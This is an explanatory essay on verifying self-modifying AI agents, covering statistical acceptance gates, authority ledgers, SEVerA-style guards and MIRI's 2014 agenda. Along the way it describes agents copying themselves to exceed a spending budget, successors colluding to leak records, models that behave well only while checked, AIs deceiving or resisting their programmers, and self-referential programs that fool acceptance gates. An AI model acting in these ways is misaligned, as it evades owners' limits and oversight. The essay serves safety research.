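Suppose the payment agent handles 80% of bills correctly, and a rewrite repairs half of its failures. That raises the overall success rate by 0.10. The rewrite may also affect bills that the agent used to get right. If its success rate on those shifts by 0.05 on average, the worst case is that every shift is a loss, which costs 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The rewrite still gains at least 0.06. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives the general condition:

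```
gain  ≥  L − (1 − Z) × D
```

Z is the current failure rate, and L is how much the changes on failed tasks add to the overall average. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks the agent already handled. The system should adopt a rewrite only if the right side is positive.

In practice it has to estimate these quantities from tests. The paper's Two-Gate rule sets a minimum for L and a maximum for D in advance, and requires the gain to stay positive after allowing for errors in the estimates. With a minimum of 0.10, a maximum of 0.05 and errors of up to 0.02, the guaranteed gain is 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.82 × 0.07, or about 0.02. If the test were smaller and the errors could reach 0.04, the result would be negative and the rule would reject the same rewrite.

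This rule stops approving improvements once an agent is good enough. If the payment agent fails on only 5% of bills, repairing them all gains 0.05. A rule that tolerates an average change of 0.10 on the other bills must allow for a loss of up to 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, so it rejects even a perfect rewrite. An alternative rule in the same paper measures each rewrite's actual loss on those bills instead of assuming the largest allowed loss. It can approve further improvements, but in the worst case it still needs more test runs as the room for improvement shrinks.

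Such caution also discards many good rewrites. In an experiment on data-science programming, a language model proposed 288 rewrites. About a third appeared to meet the target in later tests, but the validation rule had accepted two. One rewrite had an estimated L of 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but was rejected because, with only 48 validation tasks, the lower end of the estimate was 0.038. Further runs on a separate set of tasks confirmed that it was an improvement.

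Each test also has a small chance of passing a useless rewrite, and over a long series these chances add up. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, avoid this by fixing an error budget δ for the entire series. One way to divide it is to allow attempt number k an error probability of

```
α(k)  =  δ / [k × (k + 1)]
```

The shares of the first n attempts add up to δ × n/(n + 1), which never reaches δ. With a budget of 5%, this gives:

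| Attempt | Error allowed on this attempt | Total used so far | Paired tests that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | about 2,360 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | about 2,750 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | about 3,680 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | about 5,030 |

A paired test runs the old and new programs on the same task. The last column, calculated from a formula in the paper, shows how many paired tests are enough to detect a gain of 0.1 in the average score nine times out of ten. The hundredth attempt gets a tiny share of the budget but needs only about twice as many tests as the first.

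The attempts don't have to be independent, because the probability of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the individual error probabilities. Rejected attempts use up their shares too, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The system also has to finalize the candidate before drawing fresh tests, so that the agent can't fit its rewrite to them. Wu and colleagues credit an earlier form of this kind of control to Jean Feng and colleagues, who developed it in 2021 for updates to medical software.

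The agent may change its model, training procedure or task code, but not the scoring, the test data, the acceptance rule or the record of the remaining budget. In a short demonstration, an image classifier tried two rewrites, each evaluated with 25,000 paired tests. The first raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but made no measurable difference in the fresh tests, so the system kept the current version.

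The error budget again leads to missed improvements and extra testing. In a simulation that capped each attempt at 512 tests, by the tenth attempt no possible test could have detected a gain of 0.1 more than 14.6% of the time. In another experiment, where programs chose settings for a numerical method, adopting whatever looked better after eight tests led to a bad adoption in 76.5% of runs. The error budget led to none in 2,000 runs, and the final programs were slightly better, but it used about nine times as many tests. Applying a 5% threshold to each rewrite did equally well in that experiment with fewer tests. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly any single round of fresh tests can favour a rewrite, an agent with such a budget will adopt only finitely many rewrites.

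An error budget keeps the total risk bounded however many rewrites follow, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted proof to do. But this is only the risk that a rewrite fails to raise an average score. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. A rewrite that handles many more bills correctly but empties the account once in a million bills would probably pass.

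### Spending limits that survive copying

A payment agent with a correct proof that spent ≤ budget can still overspend by copying itself. Suppose it has a budget of 100 and replaces itself with two successors that each inherit its permissions. Each successor satisfies the invariant, but together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang (2026) use almost the same example in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, and propose keeping the authority to act in a ledger outside all of the agents and sending every protected action, such as a payment, through a gateway that checks the ledger.

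The ledger treats each version of the agent as a new generation with its own number and a recorded parent, even if its code is identical to an earlier version. It then applies a rule to each kind of change:

- **Replacement:** The ledger deactivates the old agent and activates the new one in a single step. With two separate steps, a crash in between could leave both able to pay.
- **Forking:** The successors divide what remains. If the agent has spent 30 of 100, they might get 40 and 30.
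- **Revocation:** When the owner withdraws an agent's authority, all its descendants lose whatever depends on it. A copy that was offline at the time finds its saved permission refused when it next tries to act.
- **Rollback:** Restoring an old version doesn't restore its budget. If yesterday's copy of the payment agent remembers spent as 0 but the agent has since spent 60, the restored program can spend only 40.

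The ledger also records permissions as complete actions, because permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. If one successor may read customer records and another may send messages to outside addresses, the two could cooperate to leak the records, although nobody authorised that. An agent can't approve its successor through several certifiers that it secretly controls, because the ledger counts them as one source.

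Zhu and Wang allow the agents to change their code, models, tools and memory in any way, and assume that the agents may be hostile. The ledger, the gateway, the records of descent and the list of trusted certifiers must stay out of the agents' reach. Under this condition, Zhu and Wang prove that the total authority of all active descendants never exceeds the original grant. The proof also assumes that every protected action passes through the gateway and that the records are complete and authentic. Their prototype doesn't check callers' identities cryptographically, which a real deployment would have to do.

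The prototype made the correct decision in all 32 test cases in each of two software set-ups, and it passed all 16 tests in which a crash interrupted it. It also worked around a modified part of the Darwin Gödel Machine. These tests check the rules on a small number of cases and don't show how the system performs under heavy use. The main drawback for the agents is lost flexibility. One successor may run out of money while its sibling still has some, and the ledger refuses an action when it can't confirm that the permission is current.

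### Why goals are harder to guarantee than outputs

None of these methods proves that a language model still has the goals its designers intended or that its general reasoning is still sound. The theorem behind SEVerA holds for every setting of a model's parameters, including settings that would make the model try to cheat its owner, so it provides no evidence about whether a particular model would do so. Lean likewise accepts a correct proof from any source, and the ledger enforces the same limits on loyal and hostile agents. The guarantees survive retraining and rewriting because they do not depend on the agent's goals or general reasoning.

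A contract on outputs is easier to state than one on a model's goal because a program can evaluate it on one input and one output. To check a payment, the guard needs only the amount, the budget and the total spent so far. A model's goal concerns what it would do in every situation, including ones that nobody has thought of. No known formula takes a model's billions of learned numbers and returns "true" if the goal they produce is the right one. A model's good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that its goal is right either, because a model that wants to help its owner and one that behaves well only while someone is checking could give the same answers to every test. Duan and colleagues call such models verifier-equivalent.

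The payment agent could do a lot of harm without breaking its contract, for example by always choosing the bills of one supplier who overcharges. The owner could add a clause about fair prices, but would first have to define them, and the agent might still favour the supplier in some other way. The guard can fall back on a payment of 0 when a payment is forbidden, but no simple, verified program could take over the general judgement of a model whose goals have changed. The owner could only restrict the model or switch it off.

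At least for an agent that reasons by formal proof, sound reasoning is easier to specify than good goals. The reflection principle specifies it exactly, but the Löbian obstacle makes the principle hard to prove. The four methods avoid this obstacle because they never require anyone to trust a conclusion merely because the agent has reached it.

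## Why did the 2014 agent-design agenda leave program verification out?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hoped to learn how to design an agent smarter than people that would pursue the right goals even in situations nobody had foreseen, not just how to limit what an agent can do. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the research agenda for this work, which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced on 23 December 2014. The agenda was MIRI's first, according to its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018).

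### What the agenda was for

Soares and Fallenstein start from the observation that more resources help with almost any goal. By default, then, a superintelligent agent would have reasons to take resources that people use, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. Preventing this meant meeting three challenges:

- creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it
- specifying beneficial goals formally
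- making sure the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since early versions will contain mistakes.

Four of the agenda's six topics fall under highly reliable agent design, the agenda's name for work on the first challenge. An agent is part of the world it is trying to understand, so it needs a way to model a world that contains it. It also needs a rule for comparing actions, including those it will not take, and a way to reason under uncertainty about what follows from facts it already knows. Finally, it needs a way to judge successors smarter than itself, which the agenda calls Vingean reflection.

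Soares and Fallenstein argue that even extensive testing can't give enough confidence in such an agent. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described a search program that was supposed to design an oscillator. Instead, it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would never have revealed this, and a proof about the simulated board would have missed it too, because the proof relies on the model of the hardware being accurate.

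The agenda therefore calls for a formal understanding, which consists of a precise account of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why this particular system can be expected to solve it. These correspond roughly to a specification and a proof. The explanation has to wait until somebody designs a practical system, so the agenda concentrates on the account of the problem.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the first part with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly in principle, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. No computer can do this in practice, but chess programs still use the idea of a tree of moves. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do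 for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

When Soares announced the agenda on an online forum, one reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI itself. Soares agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable, but replied that none existed and that researchers could look for idealised solutions like Shannon's without one. Another reader suspected that there was no ideal solution to find. On this view, human-like intelligence is a changing collection of learned rules of thumb, and its goals drift as it learns, so a reliable version is a contradiction in terms. Soares accepted that a general agent would keep learning new ways to solve problems, but he didn't think this ruled out reliability.

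### Four criteria for choosing problems

Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics by four criteria. The first was that a problem be tractable, with concrete open questions researchers could make progress on immediately. Most of the work of aligning a real system can't begin until someone has a design for it, so they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. Solutions to these would be useful whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

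A problem should also be uncrowded, which rules out subjects that already attract a lot of research and problems that AI researchers would probably solve in the normal course of their work.

Soares and Fallenstein used "focused" to mean that a solution should help people design aligned systems in particular, not just more capable ones. They feared that somebody might build powerful AI long before anyone had the tools to use it safely. Some readers thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress on these topics might help with intelligent systems of every kind, but expected it to help much more with aligned ones.

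Finally, they expected AI to do much of the later research, so they wanted problems that people can't safely delegate to it. An AI with poor eyesight has a reason to improve its own vision, and a capable automated engineer could work on computer vision even if it couldn't see well. But if an AI has reasons to deceive its programmers, nobody should ask it to remove those reasons. People also have to understand a task before they can delegate it. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to its rules, but without that knowledge they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and couldn't judge the answer.

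### The sentence about verification

The agenda uses program verification as an example of its second criterion. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial in the design of extremely reliable programs", but with a small institute's time to allocate, they omit it "primarily because a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic." They don't claim that verification is unnecessary or that it couldn't work for AI.

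The word "primarily" allows for other reasons, though Soares and Fallenstein give none. Lack of focus might be one, since verification is useful for all kinds of software, but it can hardly have been decisive, because they kept decision theory, which also has general uses. Verification was certainly tractable, as seL4 and CompCert had shown.

The sentence about verification appears word for word in both versions of the agenda, which share the report number 2014–8. The earlier version is *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), whose title and opening lines MIRI quoted in its December announcement. Section 5, near the end, gives the reasons for choosing the topics. The revised version, which has "Agent Foundations" in its title, moves these criteria to the introduction. Soares and Fallenstein toned down some other claims in the revision. They had written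 that the theory they hoped for would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design, and they changed the word to "markedly".

Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave the same reason in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a guest post for the Future of Life Institute. He wrote that formal verification for near-future AI systems already received significant funding, while the problems MIRI had chosen received little attention. The post also suggests a second reason for the omission. He pointed out that there were no concrete designs for human-level AI to test or verify, so research on such systems had to be theoretical for the time being.

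### The drone and the general

Soares and Fallenstein thought that existing verification techniques could hold a military drone to its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general would be "a different problem altogether".

Suppose the drone may fire only after a human operator approves, and never within 500 metres of a hospital on a list. Programmers can put both conditions in a test just before the command to fire. The proof, which resembles the one for the payment step, then shows that the program can't reach the command without passing the test, however the program selects a target. It assumes that the list is complete and that the drone's position data is accurate.

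The general is freer to invent strategies and, as Soares and Fallenstein add, has more opportunities to affect the future. Suppose it orders an attack on a power station ten kilometres from the nearest hospital. The attack breaks neither rule, but it cuts off the hospital's electricity. If people add a rule about power stations, the general may block the road that brings fuel for the hospital's generator. Each new rule covers a strategy that somebody has already thought of.

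Proofs about the drones would still be useful if the general commanded them. As long as every drone applies its own test and the general can't reprogram it, no order can make one fire at a listed hospital. But such a proof doesn't show that the general is fighting the war as its government would wish, and nobody has written a specification for that.

### What the agenda kept

The drone and the general appear in the agenda's section on Vingean reflection because an agent that builds a smarter successor faces a similar difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably write a generally intelligent program that would then improve itself or build something smarter, rather than write a superintelligent program directly. The result would depend entirely on how well the first program reasoned about its successors.

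People who need extremely reliable systems, such as autopilot software, often turn to formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI might do the same before a dangerous self-modification. It would mostly reason under uncertainty, but critical decisions might need "something akin to formal verification". They therefore thought formal logic was a good place to start studying Vingean reflection, and this led them to the Löbian obstacle. They thought it prudent to check the agent's methods for judging its successors in particular, because this step matters so much and human designers make mistakes. In principle, an agent that reasoned perfectly under uncertainty would also judge its successors well, and Vingean reflection would need no separate treatment.

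The agenda thus leaves out proving things about programs that people have written, but keeps the question of how an agent could prove things about a successor. A later post, *MIRI's Approach*, helps explain why MIRI treated these differently. MIRI looked for research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example with unlimited computing power. The post's example is a Jupiter-sized computer whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to program it, because nobody knows how to write a model of the world in which the program could find the diamonds and keep finding them after learning that atoms have parts.

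Ordinary verification looks much easier by this standard. With unlimited computing power, one could check every possible proof in order of length and eventually find one showing that a program meets its specification, if such a proof exists. The hard part is finding proofs with the computers and people available, and the verification community was already working on that. More computing power doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove no matter how long the search runs.

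### Proofs about chips and proofs about the world

The idea of putting a proof at the centre of self-modification is older than the agenda. In 2008, Yudkowsky compared it with proofs about computer chips. He returned to it in October 2013, in a conversation about strategy with Muehlhauser, Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) released a transcript.

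Muehlhauser compared building a safe AI to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware in case something fails. Steinhardt replied that a Mars rover benefits from an unusually simple environment. In Amodei's summary, everyone agreed that a general AI would be far harder to predict than a rover, but they disagreed about whether its designers should respond by trying harder to get formal proofs or by moving to statistical guarantees. He thought Yudkowsky favoured proofs and Steinhardt favoured statistics.

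Yudkowsky said that this didn't quite describe his view. Logic suits transistors, he explained, and chip designers had come to rely more on proof and less on statistical testing. But the world outside the chip doesn't have a structure that fits logic, so he wanted theorems about how an AI reasons, not about its surroundings. The payment agent, for example, might prove that it will correctly revise its estimate of a supplier's honesty as evidence comes in, though it could never prove that the supplier is honest.

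Even this was probably too much to ask, because following the rules of probability exactly takes more computation than any machine can do. Yudkowsky hoped at least for a proof that self-modification would improve the AI's reasoning on average, without an independent chance of error each time the AI changed itself. The AI would reason about the world in probabilities, but its mechanism for changing itself would work every time, as theorem-proving does. He would accept proofs from any source except a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its sandbox.

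Muehlhauser said that engineers already do something like this when they verify the core of an agent's decision-making, since they can't verify it against the whole universe. Yudkowsky agreed, but noted that those cores do something much simpler than reasoning with probabilities.

Yudkowsky also explained why he didn't want to rely on testing. A statistical guarantee covers further cases of the same kind, but an AI that becomes superintelligent moves to conditions that no test covered. An AI might make people happy in 10,000 trials only because its goal is to produce smiles and it has no other way to produce them. Once it could manufacture smiley faces, it would stop making anyone happy. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such a brittle idea of happiness wouldn't work well enough to become dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that this AI understands the difference between happiness and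 smiles, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal.

The example shows a weakness of testing, but the kind of proof Yudkowsky wanted wouldn't have caught the mistake either, because the AI reasons correctly before and after the change and its goal stays the same throughout. A theorem about its reasoning helps only if its designers have also got the goal right. Yudkowsky expected getting the goal right to be about 10% of the work, and the other 90% to be making sure that the rest of the AI kept the goal working through every round of self-improvement. This helps explain why the agenda gave so much space to how agents reason.

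### What MIRI said and did later

MIRI's research used verification tools even though the agenda left out program verification. Fallenstein and Kumar used them to study Vingean reflection, first in HOL4 and then in Botworld.

By 2018, MIRI was describing embedded agency as one of its main priorities since the 2014 agenda. Embedded agency is the study of reasoners that have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, have to reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work against one another. It continues the agenda's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

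In 2019, people in an online discussion asked what had become of formal verification at MIRI. One participant had found a workshop on the subject in a series called MIRIx. Another suspected that the approach had lost favour because machine learning had advanced much faster than anyone's ability to prove useful things about it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute paid for MIRIx workshops but didn't choose their topics. As far as he knew, Soares and Yudkowsky didn't consider formal verification very relevant. He hadn't polled his colleagues, and he warned that some might disagree.

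Bensinger thought the emphasis should be on strong technical insight into a system, with formal proofs mainly as a means to that end. As an example of what MIRI was looking for, he quoted a dialogue by Yudkowsky that replaces the vague hope "my AI won't want to kill anyone" with a more exact claim. The claim is that training a network on a particular objective can only lead to networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. Nobody has proved either half, but a critic can identify the argument's assumptions and challenge each one separately.

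This is a much less favorable view of verification than "absolutely crucial". Soares might therefore have given the subject little room in 2014 even if nobody else had been studying it. But Bensinger was writing about five years after the agenda and reporting his impression of what two colleagues thought, and they may have changed their minds since then. Crowding is the only reason that Soares and Fallenstein themselves gave.

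MIRI has since moved away from most of this research. In 2024 it said that alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI still does some alignment research, but it has recently concentrated on finding and explaining policies that would reduce the risks from AI.

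## Was it justified to leave verification out?

Leaving ordinary program verification to others was a sensible choice for a small institute in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein's stated reason, that many people already worked on it, is a good one, and the lack of any specification of good behaviour strengthens the case. Neither argument applies to programs that design their own replacements. Verification researchers had done hardly any work on those, and the agenda treated them mainly as a problem in logic.

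### What a small group could have added

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Four people who began a similar project at the end of 2014 would have finished at the end of 2019, adding one more verified program to a field that was already producing them. The same four people could have made up a large share of the world's effort on the Löbian obstacle. The agenda's preference for uncrowded topics rests on comparisons like this one.

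In 2017 Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which advised donors on grants. That year he reviewed MIRI's alternative, the part of the agenda called highly reliable agent design, and doubted that its formal descriptions would fit the first advanced AI systems. He gave a mature version of this research about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems. He still wanted some of it to continue, partly because he too thought other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it.

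But researchers may also avoid a topic because it is unpromising. Dewey counted the shortage of advocates among AI researchers as evidence against agent design. Crowding in verification research is therefore a good reason to leave verification out only if one already thinks the remaining topics are worth studying, and it can't show that MIRI chose the right ones.

In an exchange about Dewey's review, Soares wrote that he didn't expect a general AI's code would have to be bug-free or come with a proof of safety before it was worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely either stop the system from working or misalign it so obviously that its developers would see the danger. So by 2017, at least, his reason for leaving verification to others was not a hope that they would one day prove an entire AI safe.

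Two people who had worked on verification later came to similar conclusions about where researchers should spend their time. In 2021, a programmer who had written small mathematical libraries in Coq asked whether a specialist in verification tools could do much to prevent an AI catastrophe, and gave a probability of between two-thirds and three-quarters that the answer was no. Someone who had worked on both alignment and machine learning for verification replied that most people suited to machine learning for verification would do more good in alignment. These are only opinions, but both people had some reason to value their own verification skills.

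### Borrowing tools from a crowded field

A field with many researchers also produces tools that people outside it can use. The agenda doesn't make this argument, but MIRI's later work supports it. Existing tools supplied at least 25 of every 29 person-years of work (86%) behind Kumar and Fallenstein's self-replacing robot in Botworld, by Kumar's estimates.

The available tools didn't cover everything a self-modifying robot would need. According to the summary of Kumar and Fallenstein's project, software for formal reasoning gave too little support for self-reference, so researchers couldn't easily implement and study the partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle. The project aimed partly to encourage people who build interactive theorem provers to work on this problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, supported it with a grant of $36,750 to Kumar, then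 at the University of Cambridge.

MIRI was closely involved in the project, even though the grant looks like outsiders filling a gap that MIRI had left. Fallenstein worked at MIRI, the project's code was in MIRI's public repository, and by 2017 Kumar was using a MIRI email address. The grant was also small. It would have come to about $9,000 a year over the 4 person-years that Kumar thought the robot still needed. The verification community's size had not been enough to draw it to the problem, and the work began with a verification specialist, a MIRI researcher and a small grant.

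### Nothing to verify against

In a presentation at the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI in 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein gave another reason to hold off on verification: "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear." Soares and Fallenstein hadn't given this reason for the omission, although specifying beneficial goals was one of the agenda's three challenges. It is still a strong reason, because more people writing proofs won't help if nobody can state what an AI should do.

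Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, explain the difficulty through the general form of a verification theorem:

```
If the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.
```

A verified agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. A proof that it maximises the dirt collected would be correct, but no proof could have revealed that the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. As Russell and colleagues point out, people have no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check a specification against.

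Yoav Hollander, who created the chip-verification language e, doubted that proof worked as well as outsiders assumed, even for chips. In an October 2015 lecture in Tel Aviv, he argued that engineers can barely prove floating-point division correct, and that at higher levels, up to whole systems such as an airport, every proof depends on narrow assumptions about the inputs and the environment. Most verification therefore consists of running a simulated design on test cases.

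This challenge to Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison between proofs about chips and proofs about self-modifying AI became the starting point for a three-hour MIRIx meeting in Israel. Hollander and one of MIRI's research associates attended. Hollander asked the group to concentrate on drones and self-driving cars because verifying a general AI was so much harder. The most advanced developers of self-driving cars were testing their complete software on thousands of variations of real traffic, such as a recorded drive with an added pedestrian who jumps into the road.

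Aur Saraf, who hosted the meeting, proposed a tool that would check an AI's goal for ten simple perversities. It might show a researcher that the AI would have turned everyone into paperclips, then that the corrected version would have frozen everyone, and then that the next version would have turned the universe into molten gold. Saraf hoped that a few rounds of this would make researchers more careful about running their programs. However, a goal that passed all ten checks could still be bad.

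Christiano made a similar distinction. He thought that working out which contract a component of an AI should satisfy was relevant to alignment, but he was less excited about better ways to prove that a component satisfied its contract.

All of this is a good reason not to attempt a proof that an AI behaves well in general. It is a weaker reason to leave out verification altogether, because many narrower properties had clear specifications in 2014, including spent ≤ budget. Kumar suggested looking for ways to reduce safety problems to functional correctness, which means that a piece of code computes what it should. Systems built on seL4 already work this way. An argument about the system's architecture shows that the system is secure if the kernel meets its specification, and a separate proof shows that the kernel does. Similarly, if only the payment step can send money, a proof about three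 lines of code is enough to show that the agent's total spending stays within budget. A group interested in agent design could have looked for more architectures like this without first defining good behaviour.

### An empty corner

In the presentation where they called proofs premature, Kumar and Fallenstein still thought there was "one area where formal methods could shed light now", which was how a reasoner can rely on another reasoner at least as powerful as itself. Most of the verification community studied programs that people had written, or code that a program generated by fixed rules. By the agenda's own criterion, then, self-replacing reasoners were an uncrowded topic, even though verification as a whole was a crowded field.

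Soares and Fallenstein evidently saw this, since they kept Vingean reflection. But they gave less attention to the practical work between their theory and ordinary verification, which is to put a reflection principle into a theorem prover, build an agent that uses it, and find out what goes wrong. This criticism is inferred from the state of the field in 2014, and Kumar and Fallenstein didn't make it. But their project supports it. They wanted to learn "whether all the details work out" and how hard the implementation would be, and work on paper might not have exposed the two difficulties that held them up.

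Leaving out a field can also make it harder to persuade people who know its methods. Before Dewey wrote his review, the Open Philanthropy Project had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to assess five of MIRI's papers on agent design. Their overall verdict was unfavourable, but some of them found the work novel and impressive, most notably Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 paper on reflection in HOL4. This is only one paper, but it suggests that machine-checked work could earn respect from outsiders that the rest of the programme did not. MIRI always had some contact with verification, so the loss was probably modest.

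More recently, other researchers have begun to study the gates that decide whether a system may change itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a gate that must decide on every proposed change cannot accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof relies on changes whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision. Suppose a new payment program first computes whether the gate will accept it, then does nothing if it will be accepted and pays bills correctly if it will be rejected, so that either decision is a mistake. Making the gate partly random doesn't help if its error rate must stay low. The difficulty disappears if the gate only has to judge a known, finite number of changes, using a score that it can always finish computing.

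*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that faces an endless series of proposed changes. Let δₙ be the probability that it accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is beneficial. The paper asks for two things at once:

```
δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …  is finite       (the total risk stays bounded)
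t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …  is infinite     (improvements never stop)
```

This is hard because if the gate is never more than 100 times as likely to accept a good change as a bad one, the second sum is at most 100 times the first, so it is finite too. To go on accepting improvements forever within a limited risk, the gate has to keep getting better at telling good changes from bad ones. Wu and colleagues' error budget had the same problem, since it allowed only finitely many rewrites when the strength of each test had a fixed limit.

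These papers show that how crowded a research topic is can change. In 2014 MIRI had no reason to expect anyone else to study such gates, so it could not have left them out because others were covering them. A small group choosing its topics in 2026 would have to consider again whether others are covering them.

### Agendas that included verification

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's priorities appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, the year after MIRI's agenda, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting them. The three researchers gave verification a prominent place, and wanted developers to build AI on verified software and hardware and to verify the design of the AI itself. Verifying the design would be easier if an agent consisted of separate modules, such as one that predicts the world and another that chooses actions, because people could then combine guarantees about the modules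 into a guarantee about the whole agent. Russell and colleagues admitted that nobody yet had the mathematics to define and compare such designs properly.

Russell and colleagues also listed systems that modify themselves, "possibly many times in succession", as a long-term topic in verification. They described the Gödelian difficulty, cited work by Fallenstein, Soares and Weaver, and said it wasn't clear whether anyone could overcome it. MIRI's agenda put the same problem under agent design, so the two documents differ less about which problems matter than their headings suggest. Russell and colleagues were suggesting priorities for a whole field, which has room for crowded topics, while Soares and Fallenstein were deciding what a few people should work on.

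The next proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), made verification central. It describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that the AI doesn't meet it. The specification can cover outcomes, such as whether a person gets hurt, as well as the program's outputs.

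Their definition doesn't mention self-modification, and the approach doesn't depend on how the AI was produced. If the verifier has to approve every output, the guarantee would survive any rewriting of the AI, as it does with SEVerA's guards, provided the AI couldn't tamper with the verifier. The guarantee is much harder to obtain if an output is itself a new agent that will act without the verifier, because the definition requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects, which would include everything the new agent might do.

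Ammann (2026), one of Dalrymple's co-authors, sets out a narrower plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of a programme she directs at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original thesis, from early 2024, was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. AI also advanced faster than the programme had expected, and ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, which the programme will apply first to cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter.

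| Agenda | What should people verify? | Does it include self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda, 2014 | It leaves program verification to others | Yes, as a question about how an agent can trust its successor |
| Research priorities, 2015 | Software, hardware, and the components and designs of agents | Yes, as a long-term problem in verification |
| Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 | An AI or its outputs, relative to a model of the world | Not in the definition, though a fixed verifier would allow it |
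| ARIA's programme, 2026 | Software, hardware and control systems that AI helps to produce | No |

ARIA's thesis doesn't discuss agents that modify themselves, even though it is the best funded of these plans and concerns what fast-improving AI will write. This strengthens the case that self-replacing reasoners were a neglected topic, since a large new investment in verification also leaves them out. It also shows that research groups can get value from verification without solving the Löbian obstacle.

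### Does verification promise too much?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library for testing Python programs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says he likes verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but thinks its advocates have claimed too much.

He objects first that nobody can reason formally about a modern model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Even a small model has a few billion, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the proof easier but irrelevant to the real program. This is a serious objection to proving that a model's own reasoning is safe. It is weaker against Dalrymple and colleagues, who allow the verifier to check what the AI produces. The guards in SEVerA already do this for simple contracts.

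Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is to the world model. He says, roughly, that a proof relative to a model of the world moves the problem around, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing possible dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

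Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that every plan for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1 in 10,000, that lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The formula shows how quickly a guarantee weakens, but it requires an estimate of ε, and for microbiology any estimate would be a guess.

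A narrower specification avoids some of the trouble. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, as the drone checks its list of hospitals. The proof would need little biology, but it wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Finally, Hatfield-Dodds argues that verified software, which he would welcome, can't replace work on the safety of general AI. Ordinary programs won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems. Building only AI tools that answer questions wouldn't help much either, because someone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry it out.

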